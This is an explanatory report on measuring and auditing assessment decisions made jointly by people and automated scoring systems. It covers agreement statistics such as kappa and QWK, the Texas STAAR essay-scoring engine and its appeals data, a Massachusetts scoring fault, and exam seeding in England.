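# Measuring and auditing decisions made jointly by people and AI in assessment

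## What an assessment pipeline is and how its decisions are measured

An assessment pipeline is the full sequence of steps, human and machine, that turns a case into a recorded decision. The case may be a school essay, a breast scan, a job application or a defendant waiting for a bail hearing. People once carried out nearly all the steps, but software now does some of them. The recorded decision therefore often combines human and machine judgement, and measuring either alone can give a poor idea of how good the decision is.

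For example, a student might type an essay for a state school test, and a program might score it from 1 to 4. If the program cannot score the essay, a person does. Staff reread a sample of the essays the program scored, the state reports the results, and a parent who thinks a score is too low asks for another reading. Massachusetts uses roughly this process. According to *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, a page from the state's education department (DESE), trained people first score thousands of essays, the scoring system is trained on those scores, and people keep checking a percentage of responses during machine scoring. When an essay has several scores, the one that counts is called the score of record.

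Errors can enter at any of these points, and the later steps catch some kinds better than others. Few families will appeal a score that is too high, so appeals mostly correct scores that are too low. Decision quality is therefore a property of the whole pipeline. It means how accurate, consistent and fair the recorded decisions are, taking into account the harm each kind of error does.

### Who has the final say

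Pipelines differ most in how they divide authority between people and machines. Five arrangements cover most of them.

| Division of authority | What happens to the essay |
|---|---|
| Person alone | One or more markers read it and set the score. |
| Machine advises | A marker sees the program's score, then keeps it or overrides it. |
| Machine decides, with some cases routed to people | The program's score stands unless the essay falls in a random sample or the program is unsure of it. |
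| Person and machine judge independently | Each scores the essay without sight of the other's score, and a rule combines the two. |
| Machine alone, with appeal | The program's score stands unless the student challenges it. |

Independent judging needs a rule for combining the scores. McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a guide from the American testing organisation ETS, describe two. The machine score can serve only as a check, with another human reader brought in if it differs enough from the marker's score. Or the score of record can be a weighted average of the two. McCaffrey and colleagues expect averaging to give more reliable scores and prefer it where good evidence supports the machine's. With thinner evidence they would keep the machine as a check, and with weak evidence they might leave it out. If the machine scores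 alone, someone also has to build and test a separate detector for essays that are off-topic or attempt to trick the system, because a standard scoring model may not recognise them as a human reader usually can.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a study of how people's confidence responds to an AI system's, sorts the arrangements more coarsely, into AI as adviser, AI as peer, and AI as decision-maker under human supervision. In most cases of the last kind, supervision means only watching and stepping in when an anomaly is reported.

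Formal authority can also differ from actual influence. A marker who is allowed to override any score but has half a minute for each essay will probably confirm most of the machine's scores. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can mean that a machine meant to advise effectively decides the score.

Counting overrides is a poor way to tell whether a person overrides the machine when it is wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ten cases, of which a machine gets seven right. A person who accepts every recommendation makes seven correct decisions. A person who overrides only the three wrong recommendations makes ten. A person who overrides three correct recommendations and accepts the rest makes only four. The last two people both have an override rate of 30%.

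In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish following the machine too often from following it on the wrong cases. They measure reliance only on cases where the person and the machine disagree, so they need a judgement the person made before seeing the machine's. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that many working pipelines never collect one. If the marker sees the machine's score first and gives the same score, no one can tell from the file whether the marker agreed or deferred.

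### What counts as the right answer

Accuracy is how closely decisions match a reference standard, the answers treated as correct when the decisions are checked. In medicine, where the term is familiar, *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (EQUATOR Network, 2015) applies to studies that evaluate a diagnostic test against a clinical reference standard. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out minimum reporting criteria for tests that use AI. Outside medicine, choosing a reference standard is often harder, and the choice can determine how accurate the decisions appear.

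A later outcome is usually the most independent standard, because whether a tumour appeared or a defendant returned to court depends little on what an assessor thought beforehand. However, outcomes take time, and the decision often determines which outcomes can be observed. An employer sees how its recruits perform but learns nothing about the applicants it rejected, so the evidence leaves out wrongful rejections.

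No later outcome shows whether an essay's score was right, so the closest thing to a right answer is the judgement of an expert panel, which testing organisations call a consensus score. They monitor ordinary markers by comparing each marker's scores with the consensus scores for the same essays. Panels are expensive, so only small samples of essays get consensus scores, and a panel cannot correct a mistake that all its members make.

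The standard is most often ordinary human judgement, meaning the mark that a trained marker gave in the normal course of work. Such marks are cheap and plentiful, and the machine also learned from them. McCaffrey and colleagues write that in automated scoring the model almost always predicts a human rating, and that its agreement with human ratings is often the only evidence anyone offers for it.

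A high correlation between human and machine scores does not show that they measure the same thing, since reading and mathematics scores also correlate well. McCaffrey and colleagues add that disagreement between two markers differs from disagreement between a marker and a machine. If essays are assigned to markers at random, the gap between two markers' scores comes from their individual quirks, and it is related to the kind of student who wrote the essay only by chance. The gap between a marker's score and a machine's also reflects the marker's quirks, but it may include a systematic difference that is related to the kind of student. Both pairs can therefore show equal agreement even when only the marker-machine pair hides a disadvantage for some students, such as second-language writers.

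Errors that people share are even harder to find. If every marker overrates long essays, the machine learns to do the same, and comparing its marks with human marks will show excellent agreement without exposing the problem. An audit is a planned check against evidence that the pipeline did not use to make its decisions. To find a shared error, it needs evidence that does not depend on the markers' or the machine's judgements.

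### Bias, noise and validity

Consistency is how closely repeated or parallel judgements of the same case match each other. Unlike accuracy, it can be measured without knowing the right answer. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Kahneman describes a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to people who do interchangeable jobs and looks at how much their answers differ. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was about 55%.

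Once there is a right answer, error splits into two parts. Bias is error in a steady direction, overall or for one group. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. An identity that Kahneman calls trivial, and extremely important, connects them:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right score for an essay is 6 out of 10 and five markers give it 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Their errors are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean squared error is the average of the squares of those errors (1, 0, 1, 4 and 9), which is 3. The markers' average score is 7, one point too high, so the bias is 1. Noise is the standard deviation of the scores. The scores differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the squares of those differences average 2, which is the noise squared. The mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 1 + 2 = 3.

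The identity holds for any set of scores. Each error is the difference between a score and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the right answer. Differences from a group's own average sum to zero, so the cross term disappears when the errors are squared and averaged.

Bias and noise need different remedies. If the testing office averages two independent markers drawn from this group, the expected squared noise falls from 2 to 1, but the bias stays the same, however many markers are added. A program that gives the essay 7 on every run has the same bias and no noise. Its mean squared error is 1, which is lower than a single marker's, even though its score is wrong every time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the scores are used, because adding a point to every score does little harm in a ranking but a good deal at a pass mark.

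The identity can mislead when applied to a mixed population. Suppose a program gives students in one group a point too much and students in another, equally large group a point too little. Its average error is zero, so all of the error appears as noise in the formula, even though the error within each group is constant. Auditors who care about fairness have to compute bias separately for each group.

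Automated scoring is often more consistent than human marking. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that an automated scoring model gives identical responses identical scores until someone changes the model, whereas human markers drift as they gain experience or their training changes. Generative models are not guaranteed to be this consistent. Stable automated scores are therefore useful for detecting drift in the markers, and periodic human scores are useful for detecting kinds of answers that are new to the model.

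None of this shows whether a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure, which is called validity. The American professional standards for testing, quoted in Shepard (2016), tie validity to the evidence and theory behind a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. So it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what for. For example, an essay score might be good enough evidence for offering a pupil extra lessons but not for withholding a diploma.

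A scorer that only counted words would be perfectly consistent, and it would agree fairly well with human marks where better writers tend to write more. But it would not be measuring writing, and students who found out would pad their essays. No one could have predicted the padding from agreement statistics on last year's essays. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend examining what information the algorithm uses and checking that nonsense does not score well.

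### Measuring yes-or-no decisions

Many pipelines end in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a patient or release a defendant. The standard measures for these decisions are sensitivity, the share of true cases that the process catches, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out.

Suppose the detector for off-topic essays screens 1,000 essays, 40 of which are off-topic. It flags 32 of those 40, along with 48 of the 960 ordinary essays. Its sensitivity is 32/40, or 80%, and its specificity is 912/960, or 95%. It classifies 944 of the 1,000 essays correctly, an accuracy of 94.4%. Overall accuracy is close to useless when the cases of interest are rare, because a detector that flagged nothing would be 96% accurate here with a sensitivity of zero.

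Even with a specificity of 95%, a person reading the flagged essays can find that most were flagged wrongly. Only 32 of the 80 flags are correct. The other 48 are on ordinary essays, which are so numerous that 5% of them outnumber all the off-topic essays.

Lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Statistics alone cannot determine the right threshold, because it depends on how harmful the errors are. The office can tolerate many false flags if each one only sends an essay to a marker and wastes a few minutes, but not if each one gives the essay an automatic zero.

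### Measuring agreement on graded scores

Measures for scores on a scale need to reflect how far apart two scores are. The following table uses invented data to show how a marker and a program scored the same 100 essays from 1 to 4.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Human 2 | 1 | 23 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Human 3 | 0 | 6 | 22 | 2 | 30 |
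| Human 4 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays that got the same score from both. Adding up the diagonal gives 9 + 23 + 22 + 8 = 62, so exact agreement is 62%.

Some of those matches would occur even if the program handed out its scores blindly. Cohen's kappa makes allowance for that. The marker gives a 1 to 20% of essays and the program gives a 1 to 10%, so by chance both would give a 1 to 2%. The same multiplication yields 12% for a score of 2, 12% for a 3 and 2% for a 4, a total of 28%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

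κ = (0.62 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, however, so that a 3 against a 4 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 4. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual measure in essay scoring, weights each disagreement by the square of its size. In the standard form that *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) sets out, there is also a constant that scales the weights, but it cancels, which leaves

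QWK = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ ] / [ Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ ]

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the marker scored i and the program scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, which is the number of essays the marker scored i times the number the program scored j, divided by the total number of essays.

In the table, 36 essays are one point apart and 2 are two points apart. The top sum is 36 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 44. By chance alone, 46 essays would be one point apart, 22 two points apart and 4 three points apart, so the bottom sum is 46 × 1 + 22 × 4 + 4 × 9 = 170. QWK is 1 − 44/170, or 0.74.

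The same hundred essays have produced figures of 62%, 0.47 and 0.74, so a vendor and a critic could each quote a different correct figure. The QWK of 0.74 is above the threshold of 0.70 that Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, describe as an acceptance criterion for automated essay scoring. But the coefficient doesn't show that the program gave the top or bottom score to only 20 essays, compared with the marker's 40, or that it gave lower scores to 12 of the 20 essays the marker thought best. McCaffrey and colleagues treat thresholds as checkpoints in a wider review, which seems right, and the first thing to ask for in such a review is the table itself.

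Exact agreement misleads most when nearly all cases get the same score. Suppose a marker gives 90 essays out of 100 a 2, five a 1 and five a 3, while a broken program gives every essay a 2 regardless of quality. Exact agreement and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0. QWK is also 0, because the observed and expected sums are both 10. In a less extreme example from Doewes and colleagues, two raters agree on 180 of 200 pass-or-fail judgements (90%). Kappa is 0.80 when passes and fails are equally common, but 0.44 when most of the agreement falls on one answer.

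Correcting for chance can introduce distortions. QWK depends on how the scores are spread as well as on how well the two scorers agree, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a change in how common each score is can alter both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction used to calculate it. Doewes and colleagues took a table of agreements with the largest count in the middle of the scale, swapped that count with a small one at the end, and changed nothing else. QWK rose from 0.599 to 0.855, which took it from well below the passing threshold to well above it.

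QWK also depends on the length of the scale. When the same researchers trained a model on the sum of two markers' scores instead of the average, QWK on one set of essays rose from 0.81 to 0.86, though the markers' scores were the same. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) found unstable or misleading QWK values when they varied the sample size, the balance of scores and the score range. They recommend variants of another coefficient, Gwet's AC2. For all these reasons, comparing QWK across two different tests is risky, and it is much safer to compare two scorers on the same essays, against the same marks.

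Kappa and QWK compare two scorers at a time. The intraclass correlation can compare more than two, and it measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the essays. If the essays' true scores have a variance of 4, and a single marker's error adds a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation for one marker is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. Averaging two markers' scores halves the error variance and raises the correlation to 4/4.5, or 0.89. Some versions of the statistic count a marker who is always one point harsher than a colleague as disagreeing and others don't, so a report should name the version it uses.

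The intraclass correlation also limits how closely a machine can agree with human marks, because those marks contain error that even a perfect scorer cannot match. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that the highest QWK a machine can reach against the average of two markers is roughly the square root of that average's intraclass correlation. With the numbers above, this limit is √0.89, or about 0.94. Uto also derives the QWK for a machine whose errors are as large as one marker's, which here is √(0.80 × 0.89), or 0.84, while the two markers would agree with each other at no more than about 0.80.

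A machine no better than a single marker will therefore tend to agree with the markers' average more closely than the markers agree with each other. This result doesn't show that the machine marks better than people, though it is often cited as proof that it does. The gap between the two levels of agreement widens as marking gets noisier. In Uto's simulation on a scale of 0 to 10, with marker errors of about two points, agreement was 0.68 between two markers, an estimated 0.75 for a machine as error-prone as one marker, and 0.89 for a perfect scorer.

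"Perfect" here means matching the true score, which Uto defines as the average score that the whole population of markers would give. That average reflects any habit that all markers share, so a machine that reached the ceiling would have learned the habit too.

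## Machine scoring with human checks in Texas school tests

Texas scores most of the written answers in its school tests with a program trained on human marks, and it checks the program's scores against further human marks. The tests, called the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), run from third grade into high school. The results help determine the A-to-F grade that the state gives each school, and a low score can put a student in a remedial class.

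Since the 2022–23 school year, state law has limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of a test's points, so students now write much more. They gave about 15.8 million written answers in 2024, and the law allows 21 days to report results, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' ruling on the scoring system, *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, began using an automated scoring engine in December 2023. The agency estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*).

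### From field test to score of record

Each reading and language test has two short questions and an essay. One short question asks students to rewrite a sentence or two and is scored 0 or 1. The other tests comprehension of a passage and is scored 0 to 2. Markers give an essay 0 to 3 points for Ideas and 0 to 2 for Conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation). An essay that gets 0 for Ideas automatically gets 0 for Conventions. Two markers' scores are added, so the essay is worth up to 10 points.

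The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how human markers and the scoring engine are trained. Students first answer a new question in a field test that doesn't count. Texas educators then choose answers that clearly illustrate each score and agree on the score for each answer. Markers study these examples and must pass a qualifying exercise. The engine trains on the field-test answers and the scores people gave them.

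Cambium Assessment, the company that supplies the engine, describes its workings in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a study of that year's reading and language tests. The engine measures features of writing quality, such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety, and features related to meaning. It uses natural language processing, as The Texas Tribune (2024) reported when the system went live, but it is not a chatbot, and it doesn't learn from one answer to the next. For essays it has two models on each scale. One predicts the first marker's score and the other the second marker's. Each model gives a probability for every possible score, and the engine picks the total that is most likely when it combines them. For a total of 2, the calculation is:

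P(total = 2) = P₁(0) × P₂(2) + P₁(1) × P₂(1) + P₁(2) × P₂(0)

The engine scores every answer in the English-language tests, while people score every answer in the Spanish-language versions. Fixed rules give a zero to answers that are blank, very short or mostly copied, and these are not sent to a human marker. A random sample of about 10% of the rest goes to a marker. Unusual answers also go to a marker, such as those with many words that were not in the engine's training data, or those that its two models scored more than a point apart. So do answers on which the engine has low confidence.

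| Reason for sending an answer to a person | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual answer | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| All three | 27.8% | 29.2% |

In spring 2024 the system handled 9,690,388 answers and sent 28.2% of them to people. The study's introduction gives the share scored by machine alone as 72.2%, but its tables imply 71.8%, which brings the two shares to 100%.

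Whenever a person scores an answer, the human score becomes the score of record. Short answers get one marker, and a quarter of them get a second. An expert settles any difference between the two scores. Essays always get two markers, and an expert steps in if their scores are more than a point apart. The pipeline never averages human and machine scores.

Markers don't see the engine's score. If they did, it might influence their marks, and their agreement with the engine would be a much weaker check. The random sample also supplies the marks used to retrain the engine. Without those marks, the engine would be trained partly on its own output.

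Students sat the 2024 tests between 7 and 19 April. A few days after testing closed, Cambium retrained every model on the random-sample answers that markers had scored by then. It rescored all the answers with the new models and sent any newly flagged ones to people. The agency's technical advisers had recommended retraining so that scores would reflect how students wrote and how markers scored that year. However, the retrained engine can no longer be used to detect drift in the markers, because if they have become stricter since last year, retraining makes the engine stricter too.

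The retraining data also had weaknesses. Hand scores came back slowly, so Cambium had only 2,515 tenth-grade essays, 6% of its random sample, to retrain and test the models for that question. Cambium acknowledges in a footnote that the data were mainly answers on which two markers had agreed. The engine therefore learned this year's standard mostly from answers that were easier to score.

### How the confidence model works

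The engine's confidence value is a prediction of whether a person would give the same score. To build the model behind it, Cambium takes answers that have both a machine score and a final human score, and records a 1 where they match and a 0 where they don't. It then fits a probit regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(match) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's describe the pattern of the engine's outputs for an answer, the b's are the weights that best fit the recorded matches, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the engine gives one answer a 95% probability of scoring 1, and another a 48% probability of scoring 1 and a 46% probability of scoring 2. The second is on the border between two scores, and markers will have disagreed with the engine more often on answers like it. For an essay, Cambium puts the values for Ideas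 and Conventions on a common scale and adds them.

Answers below the 10th percentile of confidence go to a person. Because the threshold is a percentile, each model sends about a tenth of the answers to people however well it scores. The low-confidence share in the table is higher because the original and the retrained models could each flag an answer. In practice, the threshold is used to control how much scoring people do. The agency aims to have people score about 25% of answers, and the study discusses raising the threshold or enlarging the random sample if another change to the routing would leave the total short.

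The confidence model was trained on answers held back from the retraining set, so it had few examples of the hard cases it has to find. It also can't find errors that the markers and the engine share, because it counts matching scores as a success even when both are wrong.

### What the spring 2024 study found

Cambium applied three tests to each question. Exact agreement between the engine and the final human score could be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two markers. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) could be no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two markers. Essay totals had no comparable figure for two markers, so their QWK had to reach 0.70. The standardised mean difference (SMD) had to lie between −0.15 and 0.15.

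The SMD is the gap between the average human score and the average machine score, divided by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely both sets of scores spread:

SMD = (mean human score − mean machine score) / pooled standard deviation

On the third-grade comprehension question, markers gave an average score of 0.81 and the engine 0.91, with a pooled standard deviation of about 0.755. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is −0.10/0.755, or −0.13, so the engine's scores were higher on average by 13% of a standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation allows comparisons between questions with different scales. The SMD measures bias relative to human marks but not noise, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

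Every question passed on the random sample. The averages for short answers were:

| | Two markers | Engine and marker |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample: exact agreement | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Random sample: QWK | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low-confidence answers: exact agreement | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| Low-confidence answers: QWK | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The engine's scores matched markers' scores slightly more often than markers' scores matched each other, but this doesn't show that the engine marks better than they do. The sample also slightly overstates the engine's agreement with markers, because it includes the answers that Cambium used for retraining.

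On essay totals, QWK ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, which suggests closer agreement than the underlying scores show. For sixth-grade Ideas, QWK was 0.88, but the engine matched the human total on only 52% of essays and was two or more points away on 13%.

Cambium repeated the tests for boys and girls, three racial and ethnic groups, economically disadvantaged students and "emergent bilingual" students, who are still learning English. Essay scoring passed for every group. On average, the engine was very slightly more generous to emergent bilingual students than markers were, so there is no sign in this study that it penalises second-language writers more than people do. The comparison can't show whether people penalise them unfairly. The only failure was on a tenth-grade comprehension question, where exact agreement fell just outside the limit for boys and for emergent bilingual students.

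The engine did much worse on low-confidence answers, as expected if the confidence model works. On short answers, its agreement with markers fell by about 15 percentage points, while agreement between markers fell by only 6. For tenth-grade Conventions, QWK between the engine and the markers was just 0.38. Markers also found low-confidence answers harder than usual, so their scores on them are less reliable than the average human score.

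Engine and marker disagree on about 13 short answers in every 100, and the study's averages suggest that the low-confidence route catches roughly 5 of these disagreements. The route takes about 19% of the answers left after the random and unusual ones have gone to markers, and engine and marker disagree on 27.5% of those it takes. The other 8 disagreements are among answers that no person sees. On this estimate, a marker would have given a different score to nearly one in ten of the short answers that the machine scored alone, or more than 400,000. Two markers would have disagreed with each other on about one in seven, so most of these disagreements probably reflect ordinary variation in marking.

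### The zeros that no one checks

After the 2024 tests, superintendents complained about the high number of zeros. Stephanie Elizalde, the superintendent in Dallas, told NBC DFW that between 45% and 50% of students were scoring zero on written answers, depending on the grade. The random sample gives little evidence that the engine was unusually harsh. In all eight grades, human markers gave a zero for Ideas more often than the engine did. In fifth grade, the markers gave a zero to 47% of the essays, while the engine gave a zero to 38%.

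However, the random sample is drawn only after fixed rules have given some essays a zero and removed them. An essay gets a zero if it has eight words or fewer, or if at least 80% of its text matches the passage, the question or the directions. Neither kind goes to a marker. In third grade, 9.6% of essays were too short and 5.4% were copied, about 15% in total, or nearly 54,000 essays. Cambium's agreement figures therefore describe how well the engine scores the remaining essays, excluding any others to which the engine or a marker assigned a special code.

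The agency's 2023 description lists short and copied answers among those that receive such codes, and says that answers with codes go to trained markers. In spring 2024, however, six of the nine codes led to an automatic zero.

Most of these zeros are probably right, since a child can't show much in eight words. The zeros from the copying rule are less certain, because a third-grader might copy most of a passage and still add two or three sentences worth a point. Poorer children also seem to get these zeros more often. In every grade, economically disadvantaged students made up a smaller share of the essay sample than of the sample for the comprehension question, to which neither rule applied. In third grade the shares were 57.1% and 59.3%.

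Checking the automatic zeros would take little work. If markers read 300 randomly chosen responses that had automatically received a zero and found that none deserved a point, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. That would still allow about 500 wrong zeros in third grade, but there is currently no such limit.

### What a successful appeal shows

Parents and districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received higher scores, as The Dallas Morning News reported in *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). A review can't lower a score, and the $50 fee applies only if the score stays the same. Elizalde said the results affected trust in the system.

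Rescoring would raise some scores even if no machine were involved. In a simple example, people do all the marking, and a score is a point too low a quarter of the time, right half the time and a point too high a quarter of the time. A second marker with the same error rates rescores some tests chosen at random. The new score is higher if the first was low and the second isn't (1/4 × 3/4), or if the first was right and the second is high (1/2 × 1/4), which adds up to 5/16, or 31%, of the rescored tests. Another 31% get a lower score, which the rules discard.

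Districts don't choose at random, however. They look for scores that seem too low. Suppose they are moderately good at this and submit 1,000 tests:

| First score | Tests submitted | Chance of a rise | Tests that rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point too low | 500 | 75% | 375 |
| Right | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| One point too high | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Nearly 48% of the test scores rise, although the marking has no bias. The amount of noise in this example is invented, but real markers are noisy too. In the 2024 random sample, two markers gave different Ideas scores to about 36% of essays, though their average scores were almost identical. A second marker would therefore have raised the scores of about 18% of randomly chosen essays on that scale alone.

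So Dallas's 35% is not evidence of machine error. The success rate has also fallen as requests have grown, as happens when districts submit less obvious cases. Statewide, about 28% of roughly 21,600 requests led to a change in 2025. Menchaca reports that about 21% of 64,489 requests in 2026, just over 13,300, led to a higher score.

In the 2026 figures, people had given the first score in 42% of the cases where rescoring raised it, although they score only about a quarter of answers. An answer scored by a person was therefore about twice as likely to have its score raised as one scored by the engine. This does not fit the complaint that rescoring mainly corrects the computer. It also doesn't show that the engine is the better marker, because people get the hardest answers and nobody has published how rescoring requests divided between human and machine scores.

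The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% of the scores rose, nearly 40% of them by four or more points out of ten. Excluding third grade, about 30% of the district's rescores went up. Across the state, about 70% of third-grade rescores went up. In the example above, even a district that submitted only tests that had been scored too low would see no more than 75% of scores rise, and none by four points.

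The scoring scale may be part of the explanation. A zero for Ideas forces a zero for Conventions, and the scale counts each score twice. If rescoring raises an essay's Ideas score from 0 to 1, and the essay also earns a 1 for Conventions, its total rises from 0 to 4. A disagreement over one borderline judgement can therefore look like a large scoring error. Dallas may also have been more selective in its third-grade requests, which made up only 8% of its total although third grade is one of eight tested grades.

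Even so, selection can only find essays that already deserved four more points. The same fee and the same ban on lower scores applied in every grade, so they don't explain why third grade stood out. An agency official told another superintendent that the changes reflected the "inherent variability in evaluating writing" and that districts tend to submit tests likely to change. That explains the 30% well but the 85% poorly. It seems more likely that something in the 2025 pipeline scored a particular group of third-grade essays too low. The automatic zeros are an obvious possible cause, since third grade had more of them than any other grade in 2024, but no published data for 2025 show which zeros came from the rules.

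The agency could settle much of this. If it kept to its usual design, it has human and machine scores for a random tenth of the 2025 third-grade essays, and those would show whether the engine was too harsh. But the latest automated-scoring study listed in the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* is for spring 2024. For 2025 and 2026, the public has mostly appeal counts. The agency points out that the changes affected less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers, a figure reported in San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). That percentage is no better as an error rate than Dallas's 35%, because using it that way means assuming that every answer nobody reread was scored correctly.

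Because appeals can only raise scores, they also favour districts that make many of them. Arlington submitted 4,370 requests in 2025, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*, from CBS News Texas, reported that six of the district's schools gained a letter grade and 38 others gained points after it appealed over writing scores it thought were too low. A school with the same students in a district that made no requests would have kept its lower rating. Seven students at one Dallas high school went from failing their English test to passing after appeals. The principal doubted that many parents there, most of them on low incomes, would have risked $50 themselves.

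### The court's answer

Five districts, later joined by 28 more, sued in 2024 to stop the state from publishing school ratings based partly on machine-scored tests. A trial court blocked the ratings. On 3 July 2025 the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the claims.

The court's reasoning was mostly about who could give evidence on which questions. The state's education commissioner is immune from suit unless he acts outside his legal authority, and Texas law doesn't say whether people or machines should score the tests. It does require an independent body to find the tests valid and reliable, and the court held that an expert advisory committee had done so. Members of that committee testified in favour of automated scoring. One of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard, said that it did better than a second human reader would. The districts called no testing experts, only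 administrators who found some results surprising. The court held that the administrators' testimony was no evidence on a technical question, and added that some odd results are inevitable among more than 100 million answers.

The court wrote that a score changed on rescoring shows whether the engine and a marker agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" This is correct, but the same limit applies to the 2024 study, which also measures agreement between the engine and markers and so can't show that either was right. When the two scores differ, the state already makes the human score the score of record.

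The argument about surprising results is strong against hand-picked examples but would be weaker against a full set of data. The districts had asked for such data, requesting rescoring requests and essay scores broken down by school and type of student. A dissenting judge would have allowed them to seek more evidence, but the majority considered the request too broad. The court therefore never examined evidence that could have shown a systematic fault. It ruled four weeks before the press reported the Dallas third-grade results.

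### Errors outside the agreement figures

Massachusetts had a clearer failure in the same summer. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed that some students' scores didn't fit their essays. An assistant superintendent rescored one essay from zero to six out of seven. Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) that the state traced the problem to a temporary technical fault that had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The state's contractor rescored the affected essays.

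Markers in Massachusetts also score 10% of the essays to check the engine. If the check was random and the fault had already occurred, they would have read about 140 of the affected essays. Yet the state says it learned of the problem while districts were reviewing their preliminary results. Comparing averages would have helped little, because even if every affected essay had lost six points, the statewide average would have dropped by only about 0.01 of a point, far too little to fail a test like Texas's limit on SMD. A rule that sent essays to an investigator when the human and machine scores differed by, say, four points would have had a much better chance of catching the fault.

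Texas found a different kind of error in 2026, in answers that the scoring engine had never graded. The questions ask students to type only a number, a word or a short phrase. During an annual review, subject experts looked for answers that deserved credit but didn't fit the original scoring rules. An agency spokesperson's example was a student who types "ferst" when the right answer is "first". The Texas Tribune reported in September that about 27,200 students gained credit, 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams reviewed, and that five districts and nine schools got higher ratings. No scores went down here either. Unlike rescoring requests, the experts' review didn't depend on whether a district was willing to ask or pay, and it raised about twice as many results as that year's 64,489 requests did.

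## Language models and human markers in university and school examinations

England's exam boards still use people to mark the written answers in GCSEs and A levels, the main school exams at 16 and 18. The boards check these markers while they work, mostly by a method called seeding. *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 report by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira for the regulator Ofqual, describes the process. Senior examiners choose some real answers and give each a "definitive" mark. The marking software then adds these seeds to each marker's on-screen queue, where they typically make up about 5% of the work. Markers don't know which answers are seeds. If a marker's score is too far from the definitive mark, the board can offer guidance, retrain the marker or stop them from marking. The student who wrote the answer gets the definitive mark whatever the marker decides.

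Because many markers score the same seed, the board can see whose marks differ from the rest. If the most common mark for a seed differs from the definitive mark, the definitive mark may be wrong, though boards keep no formal record of who set it. A board could make its markers look better by choosing seeds that are easy to mark.

### The chance of getting the senior examiner's grade

Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marks from the summer 2017 exams, nearly all of them on seeds, to estimate how often students get the grade that the definitive marks would give them. For each question they calculated the average gap between markers' scores and the definitive mark, and the variance of that gap. They then added up the averages and the variances across all the questions in a qualification:

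variance of total error ≈ V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ

They assumed the total error was normally distributed and calculated, for every possible total mark, the chance that the error would leave a student in the same grade. The published figure is the average of those chances, weighted by how many students got each mark. It ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The chance of getting either the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95 in every qualification.

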